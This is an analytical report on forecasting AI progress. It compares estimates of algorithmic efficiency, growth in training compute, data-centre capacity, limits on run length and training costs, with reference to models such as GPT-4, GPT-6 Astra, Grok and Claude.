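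The best-documented saving at a closed laboratory came from reasoning training, which let OpenAI build GPT-5 with less compute than it used for GPT-4.5. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, four months before DeepSeek, an open developer, followed with R1.

Some of the savings in open models may also have depended on closed ones. In January 2025, OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen some evidence of DeepSeek training on the output of OpenAI's models. If that is correct, OpenAI paid part of the cost of V3's abilities, and V3's training compute of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP understates the total compute needed to produce them.

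### Measurements of the efficiency rate

Researchers have tried to measure the efficiency rate in several ways, some with open models only and some with a mixture.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. Each evaluation measured how well a model predicted the text in one of two standard collections, Wikitext and Penn Treebank. The authors started from a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's loss from its parameters (N) and training tokens (D), and let both become more effective each year:

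loss = E + A / (N^α × e^(a × years)) + B / (D^β × e^(b × years))

E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training data became. The fitted values of a and b measure how much faster loss fell than the growth in N and D can explain. Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, falling by a factor of 2.8 a year. Their 95% interval is 5 to 14 months, or a factor of 5.3 to 1.8 a year. The estimate covers only pre-training.

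Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, ran an experiment instead. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published open model recipe, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and a public text dataset. They trained models using different combinations of the two, with up to 10^19 FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better model recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a combined factor of about 44, or 1.9 a year.

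The "densing law" also comes from open models, but it concerns model size. In *Densing Law of LLMs*, Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024) trained a series of small reference models and used them to predict how many parameters a reference model would need to match an open model's scores. They defined the open model's capability density as that number divided by the model's actual parameter count. Density roughly doubled every three months, or about 16-fold a year.

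*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) also cites a study by Gundlach and colleagues of how the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell over time. They used only open models, to limit the effect of competition on prices. After removing the fall in hardware prices, they found an efficiency gain of about 3× a year.

The broadest attempt is *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Epoch AI researchers wrote with colleagues at Google DeepMind. They combined 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each model. To separate efficiency from compute, they assumed

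capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

where k shows how much capability a model gains from more compute, and b shows how good its algorithms and data are. They estimated k from three open families, LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, because the models in each family share a recipe and differ mainly in compute. The average was 0.168. With k fixed, they could calculate b for every model of known compute. Among models at the frontier of capability, b rose by 0.297 a year:

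annual saving in compute = e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The range across the three families runs from 1 to 50.

Comparing DeepSeek's V3 with GPT-4 gives a rough check on these rates. V3 took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. GPT-4, released 21 months earlier, took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25, or 6.4 times as much. If the two models were equally capable, efficiency improved by a factor of 2.8 a year. V3 was probably the better model, so the true rate for this pair would be higher.

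| Source | What became cheaper | Models | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Training compute for a benchmark score, small runs | Open recipes and data, 2019–2025 | 1.9 |
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training compute for a given loss | Research models, 2012–2023 | 2.8 (1.8 to 5.3) |
| V3 against GPT-4 | Training compute for roughly equal ability | One open, one closed | At least 2.8 |
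| Gundlach and colleagues | Price of a benchmark score, without hardware gains | Open | 3 |
| Amodei | Training cost for a given ability | A guess | 4 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Training compute for a given capability | Open and closed | 6 (1 to 50) |
| Xiao and colleagues | Parameters for a benchmark score | Open | 16 |

### Why the rates disagree

The figure of 16 a year is the easiest to explain, because a smaller model isn't necessarily cheaper to train. Meta trained Llama 2 70B on 2 trillion tokens and Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion. If the two were equally good, density would have risen almost ninefold, yet the newer model took only 14% less compute. Anyone who used the densing law to forecast training costs would have expected savings that developers gave up by training small models on more data to make them cheaper to serve.

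The values of 2.8, 3 and 4 measure different things, so they don't independently confirm one rate. Ho and colleagues measured the compute needed to predict text, and Gundlach and colleagues measured the price of using a model. Amodei's guess seems to include better hardware, which can make a large difference over several years. *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training* estimates that pre-training a GPT-3-level model came to need 170 times less compute but 414 times less hardware, so better chips contributed a further factor of 2.4.

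*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* can express the same progress at fixed compute or at fixed capability. At fixed compute, models gained about 0.3 capability units a year (range 0.1 to 0.5). At fixed capability, the compute needed fell by a factor of 6 a year, but the range widens to between 1 and 50 because converting the gain into compute means dividing it by k inside an exponential. The LLaMA 2 family has a k of 0.20, which implies a factor of 4 a year, while LLaMA 3.1 has a k of 0.12, which implies 20. The paper treats the LLaMA 3.1 result as suspect but keeps it for lack of a good reason to exclude it. The central estimate of 6 therefore depends heavily on twelve open models from one company.

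In the same paper, following the models with the highest b at each date, instead of the most capable ones, raises the estimated yearly saving from a factor of 6 to a factor of 9, with a range of 3 to 40. Comparing individual models can produce almost any rate. V3 came out five months after Llama 3.1 405B and took 11.5 times less compute to train. At that pace, compute needs would fall about 350-fold in a year, which is implausible. The gap is so large because Llama used a lot of compute for a model of its date, while V3 used little.

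Models trained on other models' output also distort the measurement, because the usual count of training compute leaves out the teacher model. Suppose a teacher with 400 billion active parameters writes a trillion tokens of training text. Generating that text takes about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, a quarter of the compute used to train V3, not counting the compute that trained the teacher. Rosetta Stone excludes models known to be distilled, but it could not exclude those whose developers hadn't disclosed the distillation.

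Some improvements also save more compute in large runs than in small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a mixture-of-experts design cuts compute by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and 4 at 10^25 FLOP. This could explain why Patel and Han found the lowest rate, since V3's run was 330,000 times larger than their largest. They think better architectures were valuable mainly because they made very large runs possible. They also suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models, which have capacity to spare, so their data result may be too high for frontier models even if their model result is too low.

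The Rosetta Stone equation assumes that efficiency gains are the same at every scale, but the paper says there wasn't enough data to test this. The assumption matters a lot here because the closed models of interest are larger than nearly all the open ones.

### Do these rates hold for closed models?

The Rosetta Stone scores include some closed models, so the method can be tried on them. GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09. With a k of 0.168, that difference would require 18.5 times as much compute at constant efficiency. If GPT-4.5's training compute was 11 times GPT-4's, the midpoint of the hardware estimate, efficiency accounts for the remaining factor of 1.7 over two years, or only 1.3 a year. If it was 3 times GPT-4's, the imputed figure, efficiency improved 2.5-fold a year. That is much closer to the rates for open models, but the imputed figure was itself derived from open models,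 so the agreement is weak evidence. GPT-4.5 also lacked the reasoning training that had raised other models' scores.

Recent Claude models suggest the opposite. Frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units a year, which at the same k is equivalent to a 26-fold increase in compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was close to the frontier in February 2025 and was trained with an estimated 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP. If a Claude model from early 2026 was also at the frontier and used the full 10^26 FLOP that McCandlish gave as a ceiling, compute would have grown about threefold in a year, and the remaining ninefold gain would have come from efficiency. The efficiency gain would be about fivefold with LLaMA 2's k and more than thirtyfold with LLaMA 3.1's.

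This calculation is rough, and "efficiency" here includes reasoning training, which raises scores by making the model compute for longer when it answers. But the result is well above the factor of 2 to 3 a year that most measurements on open models gave. An analyst who had applied those rates to Anthropic would have expected its frontier models to need more compute than they did.

### What OpenAI's loss record adds

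In November 2026, OpenAI published a record of its base models' loss, which provides evidence about efficiency that doesn't rely on benchmarks. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values. Loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70.

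Cotra and Denain, writing with Tom Cunningham for METR, fitted two straight lines to the record, leaving out OpenAI's unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

None of the open-model rates implied this. They all describe steady exponential improvement, which under an ordinary scaling law makes loss fall ever more slowly as it approaches E. A forecaster who knew in 2025 that efficiency was improving threefold a year and that compute was also growing would have expected loss to level off gradually.

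It is less clear that efficiency itself sped up sevenfold. In a LessWrong post collected under *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up pre-training for two years. In gw's account, the company solved its problems around March 2026, then applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing power at once. gw cites OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who described a model known as Spud as the combined result of two years of research.

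The catch-up account fits the slow years well. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, and that pre-training began to improve again with GPT-5.3. If OpenAI's loss was too high in 2025, the average over the whole period is more informative than either slope. From November 2022 to November 2026, the two fitted lines average about 0.047 a year. That would be roughly twice the earlier rate, a much smaller increase than the later slope alone implies. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the graph's shape may be a measurement artifact, which Mowshowitz doubts but does not rule out.

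Scores on capability tests did not jump in the same way. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a possible explanation that METR researchers offered on 5 December 2026. Models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, so a model that predicts the next token much better may not gain as much when it can reason at length. METR presented this as a hypothesis in a note that had received less review than its usual reports.

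The reverse had happened two years earlier. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds that frontier capability began to rise almost twice as fast in spring 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, when OpenAI's loss was barely changing. Efficiency rates based on loss and on capability can therefore differ widely for the same company in the same year.

### What Anthropic's figures add

Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, wrote that loss can forecast a model's strength after pre-training but does not reflect what reinforcement learning adds afterwards. The article gives examples from both companies, which the Japanese site oaoage (2026) put in a table. AECI is a capability index that Anthropic uses.

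| Model | Pre-training loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | About the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

Anthropic and OpenAI each measure loss on their own data, so the Claude models' losses are on a different scale from OpenAI's. Only the shapes of the two curves are comparable, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*.

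Loss does not capture some large gains. On the Rosetta Stone scale, o3 is 0.74 units ahead of GPT-4o. With a k of 0.168, a developer would need about 80 times as much compute to get the same improvement from a larger run alone. A forecast based only on pre-training efficiency, such as one using Ho and colleagues' rate, would have missed nearly all of this improvement.

Open models show the same pattern. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared open reasoning models whose base models had the same loss. Their capability still rose over time, about half as fast as the open frontier as a whole (52%, with a 95% interval of 35 to 75%). The result was similar whether loss was measured on code, web text or other material. So forecasters could have learned from data on open models that loss did not capture about half of the progress. But Ivanov published the analysis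 in response to OpenAI's record, and is unsure whether the result applies to closed models.

### Converting loss into compute

With a scaling law, an analyst can in principle turn a fall in loss from L1 to L2 into the increase in compute that would have produced it:

compute multiple = ((L1 − E) / (L2 − E))^(1/γ)

Here γ is the rate at which the removable part of the loss shrinks as compute grows. OpenAI has published neither E nor γ for its test text, and the answer is very sensitive to both. With a γ of 0.15, a plausible value from published scaling laws, the fall from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 corresponds to a compute increase of 10 times if E is 0.4 and about 80 times if E is 0.6. We can infer from the record only that E is below 0.68, the loss OpenAI expects to reach.

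The formula does not match outside estimates of the compute used to train GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. With the same γ, the formula implies that the fall from GPT-4's 0.91 to GPT-4.5's 0.876 takes only 1.6 to 2.2 times as much compute. GPT-4.5 took at least 3 times as much by the lowest estimate and about 11 times by the hardware estimate, before counting any gain in efficiency. Choosing γ to fit these estimates gives even less plausible results. With E at 0.4, reaching 0.76 would take about 280 times GPT-4's compute by the lower estimate and more than 100,000 times by the hardware estimate.

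With GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens. This may be part of the problem if the company did not correct for it. The newer method has a larger vocabulary and tends to produce fewer tokens from the same text, so each token carries more information and is harder to predict. If the newer method produced 5% fewer tokens on OpenAI's code, GPT-4.5's loss would be about 0.83 on GPT-4's scale, and the improvement between the two models would be more than twice as large as it appears.

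More code in the training data could also explain the better results on OpenAI's own code, since it would lower this loss without making training cheaper in general. OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing the loss and FLOP of several models of different sizes trained with one recipe. Data like this from the LLaMA families made it possible to estimate k, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has released it for its closed models.

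## Did training runs grow as fast as forecast?

Forecasters can predict the size of future training runs without an efficiency rate by assuming that training compute will keep growing as it has in the past. In May 2024, Epoch AI concluded that the compute used to train the largest models had been growing four- to fivefold a year. It recommended this rate as a baseline for forecasts, before adjusting for bottlenecks or speed-ups.

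### The models behind the trend

Epoch AI calculated the rate for several overlapping groups of models, in each case up to May 2024.

| Models | Start of period | Growth per year (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 | 4.1 (3.7 to 4.6) |
| Ten largest at any time | 2010 | 5.3 (4.9 to 5.7) |
| Ten largest at any time | 2018 | 4.2 (3.6 to 4.9) |
| Ten largest language models | Mid-2020 | 5.0 (3.1 to 7.3) |
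| OpenAI's largest | August 2017 | 5 (3 to 10) |
| Google DeepMind's largest | July 2012 | 5 (4 to 6) |
| Meta AI's largest | July 2015 | 7 (5 to 10) |

The rate since 2018 leaves out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two game-playing systems that used most of their compute to simulate games. Including them lowers the rate to 3.3.

Open models contribute little to the trend. Epoch AI names GPT-3, Megatron-Turing NLG, PaLM, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra as record-breaking models close to the trend line, and all five are closed. Of the three companies in the table, only Meta released its leading language models with downloadable weights.

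Open model families alone would have been a poor guide to growth in training compute. By the usual formula, Llama 2 70B took 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP in July 2023, and Llama 3.1 405B took 45 times as much a year later. DeepSeek's training compute rose 3.3-fold in under eight months between V2 and V3, or about 6.6-fold a year. Meta was catching up with the leaders and could hardly have managed another 45-fold increase the following year.

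Epoch AI checked its growth rate of four to five times a year by projecting forward from GPT-3, which took 3 × 10^23 FLOP in May 2020. The projection gives 1 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 and 4 to 8 × 10^25 for Gemini Ultra, released in December 2023. Epoch AI's estimates for the two models are 2 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25. However, both models were in the data used to calculate the rate. Data from before GPT-3 would have given growth of 3.2 times a year for notable models or 6.9 times a year for the ten largest, which projects to between 8 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is about a factor of three from either end of that range.

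### Extending the trend from GPT-4

Models released after May 2024 are a better test, because Epoch AI could not have used them to fit the rate. Starting from GPT-4's estimated compute in March 2023, the forecast for t years later at a growth rate of g is

training compute = 2.1 × 10^25 × g^t

The slowest of the three growth rates in the table, 3.5-fold a year, comes from Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), which multiplies growth in spending (2.6-fold a year) by the improvement in FLOP per dollar (1.35-fold).

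| Release | Outside estimate (FLOP) | At 3.5 times a year | At 4 times | At 5 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3, February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 2.3 × 10^26 | 3.0 × 10^26 | 4.6 × 10^26 |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 3.8 × 10^26 | 5.2 × 10^26 | 8.8 × 10^26 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Less than GPT-4.5 | 4.2 × 10^26 | 5.9 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^27 |

If training compute grows fivefold a year from GPT-4, the forecast matches the estimate for xAI's Grok 3 almost exactly. The match is partly luck, because Epoch AI estimated the compute of both models. Starting from Gemini Ultra instead gives about 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP, which is off by a factor of 1.3 but still very good for a forecast more than a year ahead.

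Five months later, the fivefold rate gave a figure 1.8 times the estimate for Grok 4, while the fourfold rate matched it almost exactly. All three rates gave figures within a factor of 2 of the estimates for both Grok models. The forecast therefore did well for the largest runs up to mid-2025, and better than benchmark imputation usually does.

The forecast was much less accurate for GPT-5. Training GPT-4.5 probably took no more than 4 × 10^26 FLOP, so if GPT-5 took less, the forecast based on the fivefold rate was too high by a factor of at least 2.5.

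### Why OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5

In September 2025, Epoch AI attributed the drop to the returns on reasoning training and a lack of time. Until 2024, most language models took about 100 times as much compute in pre-training as in post-training. Around September 2024, new methods made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. Because post-training made up only about 1% of a run, tripling it added very little to the total, so OpenAI could outperform GPT-4.5 on many tasks with a smaller base model.

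OpenAI could also have given GPT-4.5 the new training, but Epoch AI thinks this would have taken too long. A larger model takes more time and compute to run in the practice environments used for reinforcement learning, so every experiment is slower. OpenAI would also have needed more good training tasks. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were ahead at coding, and many people had expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023. Lower serving costs may have been another reason for choosing a small model, though OpenAI could also have cut those costs by distilling a large one.

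Epoch AI's account of GPT-5's training is an outsider's inference and does not include a FLOP figure. Later evidence supports it. OpenAI did not fully retrain its base model between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5, so GPT-5 probably did not involve a large new pre-training run. The flat stretch in OpenAI's loss record also fits this.

Some people had expected GPT-5 to repeat the hundredfold increase in training compute of earlier GPT generations. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that this would have required 800,000 H100s running for months. A hundredfold increase takes 2.9 years at fivefold growth a year, so even a model that kept to the trend would not have reached it until early 2026.

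### The largest run and the best model

Epoch AI found that most leading models from the two and a half years after GPT-4, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than three times as much compute as GPT-4. A threefold increase over that period is growth of about 1.55 times a year. Growth of five times a year would have multiplied compute by 56.

The two rates are compatible because the model with the most compute is often not the best one. Epoch AI gives the example of Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which exceeded the threefold mark without clearly outperforming rival models. Grok 4, the largest run in the table, is a more striking example. Transformer reports that evaluators did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, which used less compute. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thought that xAI had "kind of tried to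 brute force" its way to a result.

The threefold finding is uncertain because it depends on estimates for closed models. If the imputed figure for GPT-4o was too low, as the one for GPT-4.5 seems to have been, some leading models may have passed the threefold mark. They would still have been far below 56 times GPT-4's compute.

A forecaster therefore has to specify which quantity the trend is meant to predict. Four- to fivefold growth matched the largest run well until mid-2025 but was a poor forecast of the compute used to train the best model. Efficiency may help explain the difference, since a developer with better methods can produce the best model with a smaller run.

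### Did companies build the clusters on time?

A forecast of training compute also assumes that companies will have enough chips. By mid-2025, observers of data-centre construction were projecting that the largest training systems would become about 12 times as powerful every two years, or roughly 3.5 times a year. They counted 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips in the largest system of 2022 and 100,000 H100s in that of 2024, and expected 400,000 Blackwell chips in 2026 at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Across the three systems, peak speed would rise from about 7 × 10^18 FLOP per second to 10^20 and then 10^21. The first two systems already existed by then, so only the third can test the projection.

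OpenAI had at least part of Abilene working in time. The campus had just come online when Transformer wrote about it in autumn 2025. On 12 March 2026, Altman said OpenAI was "training right now on the first site in Abilene", according to *GPT 6*, a web page that collects news about the model. In September, OpenAI said it had used more than 100,000 chips at its Texas site to train GPT-6 Astra. That is a quarter of the number in the projection.

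The rest may have been on its way. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that month that another 400,000 chips would come online next (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). He did not say when they would start or what they were for, according to a Korean news article (박, 2026, *젠슨 황 "GPU 40만개 추가 가동"…AI 인프라 더 커진다*). If they are the Abilene chips, the full system was not yet running in early September and would arrive in late 2026 at the earliest.

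Other companies built systems of a similar size. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025, xAI's two Colossus sites in Memphis, Tennessee, had about 550,000 H100-equivalents and Amazon's campus for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 500,000. By about September 2026, New Carlisle had reached roughly 700,000, making it the largest AI data centre known to Epoch AI.

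The next table shows how long each system would need for a 10^27 FLOP run at 35% utilization if all its chips worked on that run. A Blackwell chip counts as 2.5 H100s.

| System | H100-equivalents | Days for 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Typical large cluster, 2024 | 100,000 | 330 |
| Abilene chips for GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | At least 250,000 | 130 |
| New Carlisle, end of 2025 | 500,000 | 70 |
| Both Colossus sites, end of 2025 | 550,000 | 60 |
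| New Carlisle, about September 2026 | 700,000 | 50 |
| Colossus 2, after its planned expansion | 1.4 million | 25 |

Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, reached a similar result from a different starting point. Lee used GPT-4's estimated compute and training time to calculate how many such runs the largest data centre could complete in a month. Twenty runs a month is 4.2 × 10^26 FLOP, so 10^27 FLOP would take about ten weeks. Doubling this capacity would take about a million H100-equivalents, more than any site was known to have around September. Lee expected Colossus 2 to have more than doubled it by the end of 2026, and Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to manage over 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027.

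By the end of 2025, companies had enough hardware for a run of 10^27 FLOP, only a few months after the fivefold trend reached that level. There is no good evidence that anyone has carried out such a run. The largest run in Epoch AI's summary from about September 2026 is still Grok 4, at around 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Some people have suggested that Grok 4 reached 10^27, a claim that Transformer considers dubious.

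At five times a year, the record should have risen 6.5-fold in the 14 months after Grok 4. It didn't, but that doesn't prove growth stopped, because a run can set a record only if someone can estimate its size. Epoch AI says it has limited data on closed models after early 2025. Its summary still gives a growth rate of 5 times a year since 2020 (range 4 to 6), which must therefore depend mostly on older models.

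### Where the capacity went

OpenAI's computing capacity grew about as fast as the trend for training runs. The company disclosed that its data centres had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures to about 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents, which is roughly fourfold growth a year.

In early 2025, a training run of 10^27 FLOP would have taken almost all of OpenAI's compute. At 35% utilization, it would need 370,000 H100s for 90 days. Josh You gave Transformer a lower figure of at least 200,000 chips, out of about 500,000 of all types, and said that tying up around half of them for three months "would be pretty irresponsible". OpenAI also needed the chips to serve its users, which took 44% of its compute by one estimate, and to run experiments.

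A lack of chips explains less and less of why training runs grew more slowly than forecast, because 370,000 H100s would have been less than a quarter of OpenAI's capacity by the end of 2025. If its capacity grew steadily, OpenAI used an average of about 900,000 H100-equivalents during 2025. At 35% utilization, these could perform about 10^28 FLOP that year. Training GPT-5, which took at most just under 4 × 10^26 FLOP, would have used about 4% of that.

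Experiments probably took a large share of the rest. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic has argued that developers need to be confident in their algorithms before they commit to a large run, and they test these algorithms in small experiments. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated OpenAI's R&D compute from its tax filings and Epoch AI's spending data. They found steady exponential growth from 2018 to 2025, with no slowdown like the one in the compute of leading models, though converting dollars to FLOP involved some guesswork about chips, prices and utilization. A forecast of OpenAI's total R&D compute would have been more accurate than a forecast of the compute used in its flagship model's final training run.

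xAI found a different use for some of its capacity. In 2026 it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic, along with part of Colossus 2. The company with the largest known training run thus handed over a site that could perform another of that size in about two months.

### The limit on run length

Training runs have also grown because they last longer. Epoch AI found that training time grew by a factor of 1.4 a year (1.3 to 1.5) across 38 models released since 2020 that were among the five largest of their time. Developers have an economic reason not to train for longer than about nine months.

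Suppose a developer has to finish a run by a fixed date and is choosing when to start. An earlier start gives the run more time, but commits it to older chips and methods. If chips and methods together improve by a factor of G a year, the value of a run lasting T years is proportional to

T × G^(−T)

This is largest when T = 1 / ln G. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and the computing power a dollar buys 1.35-fold, so G is 4.05:

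longest worthwhile run = 12 / ln 4.05 ≈ 8.6 months

The forecast limit on run length depends on efficiency data. The 1.9-fold annual gain that Patel and Han measured on open recipes would raise the limit to nearly 13 months, while the sixfold gain in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* would lower it to less than 6. Epoch AI's own interval, which assumes that developers can add new chips during a run, is 6.1 to 14.2 months. If they can't, the limit is shorter because growing budgets give them another reason to wait before starting.

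On current trends, the largest runs will reach the limit in May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If run length grows 1.4-fold a year until then, the largest runs should have lasted about four months in early 2025. That agrees with the 122-day midpoint of the hardware estimate for GPT-4.5, though that estimate also comes from Epoch AI. Redwood Research notes that reinforcement learning could make runs longer, because each step may take more time.

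According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, training compute has grown 4.8-fold a year since 2020, and longer runs account for about a third of this growth. If run length grew 1.4-fold a year, its share would be closer to a fifth (ln 1.4 / ln 4.8 = 0.21). If run length stopped increasing and nothing else changed, compute would grow about 3.4-fold a year. Developers could make up the difference with more chips, either by building larger clusters or by spreading a run across several clusters, as they did for GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Epoch AI attributes 40% of compute growth among the ten largest models to more chips, and 48% among the five largest.

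A slowdown in chip purchases would be harder to offset. Whitfill and colleagues find that OpenAI's spending forecasts imply growth close to the historical rate until about 2028 and slower growth after that.

### Did GPT-6 take more compute than GPT-4.5?

In the same September 2025 article, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5. By one estimate, developers were increasing the compute for reasoning training tenfold every four months. At that pace, post-training compute would grow from 1% of pre-training compute to the same amount in eight months, and post-training would no longer be a way to improve a model with little extra compute. OpenAI would also have many more chips by then. Epoch AI acknowledged that a shortage of good text or training tasks could limit the growth in compute.

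OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The company said the model came from its largest-ever training run, on more than 100,000 chips in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). If "largest" refers to compute, the prediction was right. The hardware also supports the prediction. At equal utilization, 100,000 Blackwell chips would match the hardware midpoint for GPT-4.5 in about a month. They would pass 4 × 10^26 FLOP, the top of the likely range for GPT-4.5, in 53 days at 35% utilization or 93 days at 20%.

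OpenAI did not say how long the run lasted. A run of 90 days at 35% utilization gives

100,000 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 86,400 × 90 ≈ 6.8 × 10^26 FLOP

The result is 3.9 × 10^26 FLOP at 20% utilization, and 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP at 35% over 150 days. More chips or lower-precision arithmetic would raise these estimates. GPT-6 Astra may therefore have used more training compute than Grok 4, and could have reached 10^27 FLOP. That would not necessarily contradict You's 2025 forecast, made to Transformer, that no new run of this size would happen until 2027, because the forecast covered only pre-training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment.

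Altman's remark in March is weak evidence of how long the run lasted. *GPT 6* guesses that he meant this model, but the model in training could equally have been GPT-5.5, which came out within about two months of the remark.

The larger run doesn't necessarily mean a larger model. GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, four to five times the price of GPT-4o, while GPT-4.5 cost 15 to 30 times as much as GPT-4o. Newer chips cost less to run per token, so price is only a rough guide to model size, but OpenAI may well have used the extra compute for more data and reasoning training instead of more parameters.

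Epoch AI deserves some credit for the prediction, since many people were saying at the time that scaling had ended. But the prediction wasn't demanding, because OpenAI's computing power had quadrupled in 2025 and GPT-6 only had to exceed a model that was already 18 months old. The prediction also relied on cluster plans and post-training trends, with no obvious contribution from open models.

Epoch AI also thought that compute would probably return to its earlier growth trend, but the evidence supports this less well. If compute grew fourfold a year from GPT-4, a training run in September 2026 would use 2.6 × 10^27 FLOP, which would take 100,000 Blackwell chips 11 months at 35% utilization. At fivefold growth, the run would use 5.6 × 10^27 FLOP and take the same chips two years. Even at the 3.5-fold rate, it would use 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP and take seven months. If GPT-6 Astra's run used 6.8 ×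 10^26 FLOP, compute would have grown only about twofold a year from the midpoint of the hardware-based estimate for GPT-4.5.

The observers who projected Abilene's size expected systems like it to train models with about 5 × 10^27 FLOP. A training run of that size would take five and a half months on all 400,000 chips, so such a model could still appear in 2027. Anthropic's 2026 releases were further below the trend. McCandlish put most of them at no more than 10^26 FLOP, which is less than 4% of what even fourfold growth a year from GPT-4 would give for September 2026.

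## Did the cost of training rise as forecast?

Forecasts in dollars are harder to score than forecasts in FLOP, because the cost of a training run can be measured in several ways. For GPT-4, the figures range from about $40 million in amortized cost to $800 million for buying the hardware, so the same forecast can look accurate or badly wrong depending on which figure the reader uses.

### How the cost trend was built

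The best-documented forecast comes from Cottier and colleagues, who estimated costs for 41 models released between October 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten most compute-intensive when it came out. They found that costs grew by a factor of 2.4 a year. The growth rate was the same in an earlier version of the analysis, which covered up to 45 models. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) summarises that earlier version for a wider audience.

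To get the amortized cost, they estimated what the chips cost to buy, including servers and networking, and how much of that value the run used up. They assumed that chips lose value as fast as newer chips improve on price, which is about 28% a year. In simplified form,

amortized cost = value per chip at start of run × chip-years × 0.32 + energy

Chip-years are chip-hours divided by 8,760, and 0.32 is a linear approximation of the yearly loss in value. The cloud cost is based by default on the rental rate for a three-year commitment, because large customers usually pay less than the list price. Cloud costs grew at almost the same rate, by a factor of 2.5 a year.

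The forecast extends the amortized trend from GPT-4's release in March 2023:

cost after t years = $40 million × 2.4^t

This calculation gives a training cost of $1.1 billion at the start of 2027. It uses no information about companies' plans, funding or efficiency gains, so any forecast that does should be more accurate.

Open models were among the 41 models but had little influence on the trend, because the method needs only chip-hours and prices, and the forecast starts from a closed model. Cottier and colleagues used open models mainly to check the method. They found only two developers that had published both the hardware they used and what they paid: BigScience, the research collaboration behind BLOOM, and Meta, for its OPT-175B.

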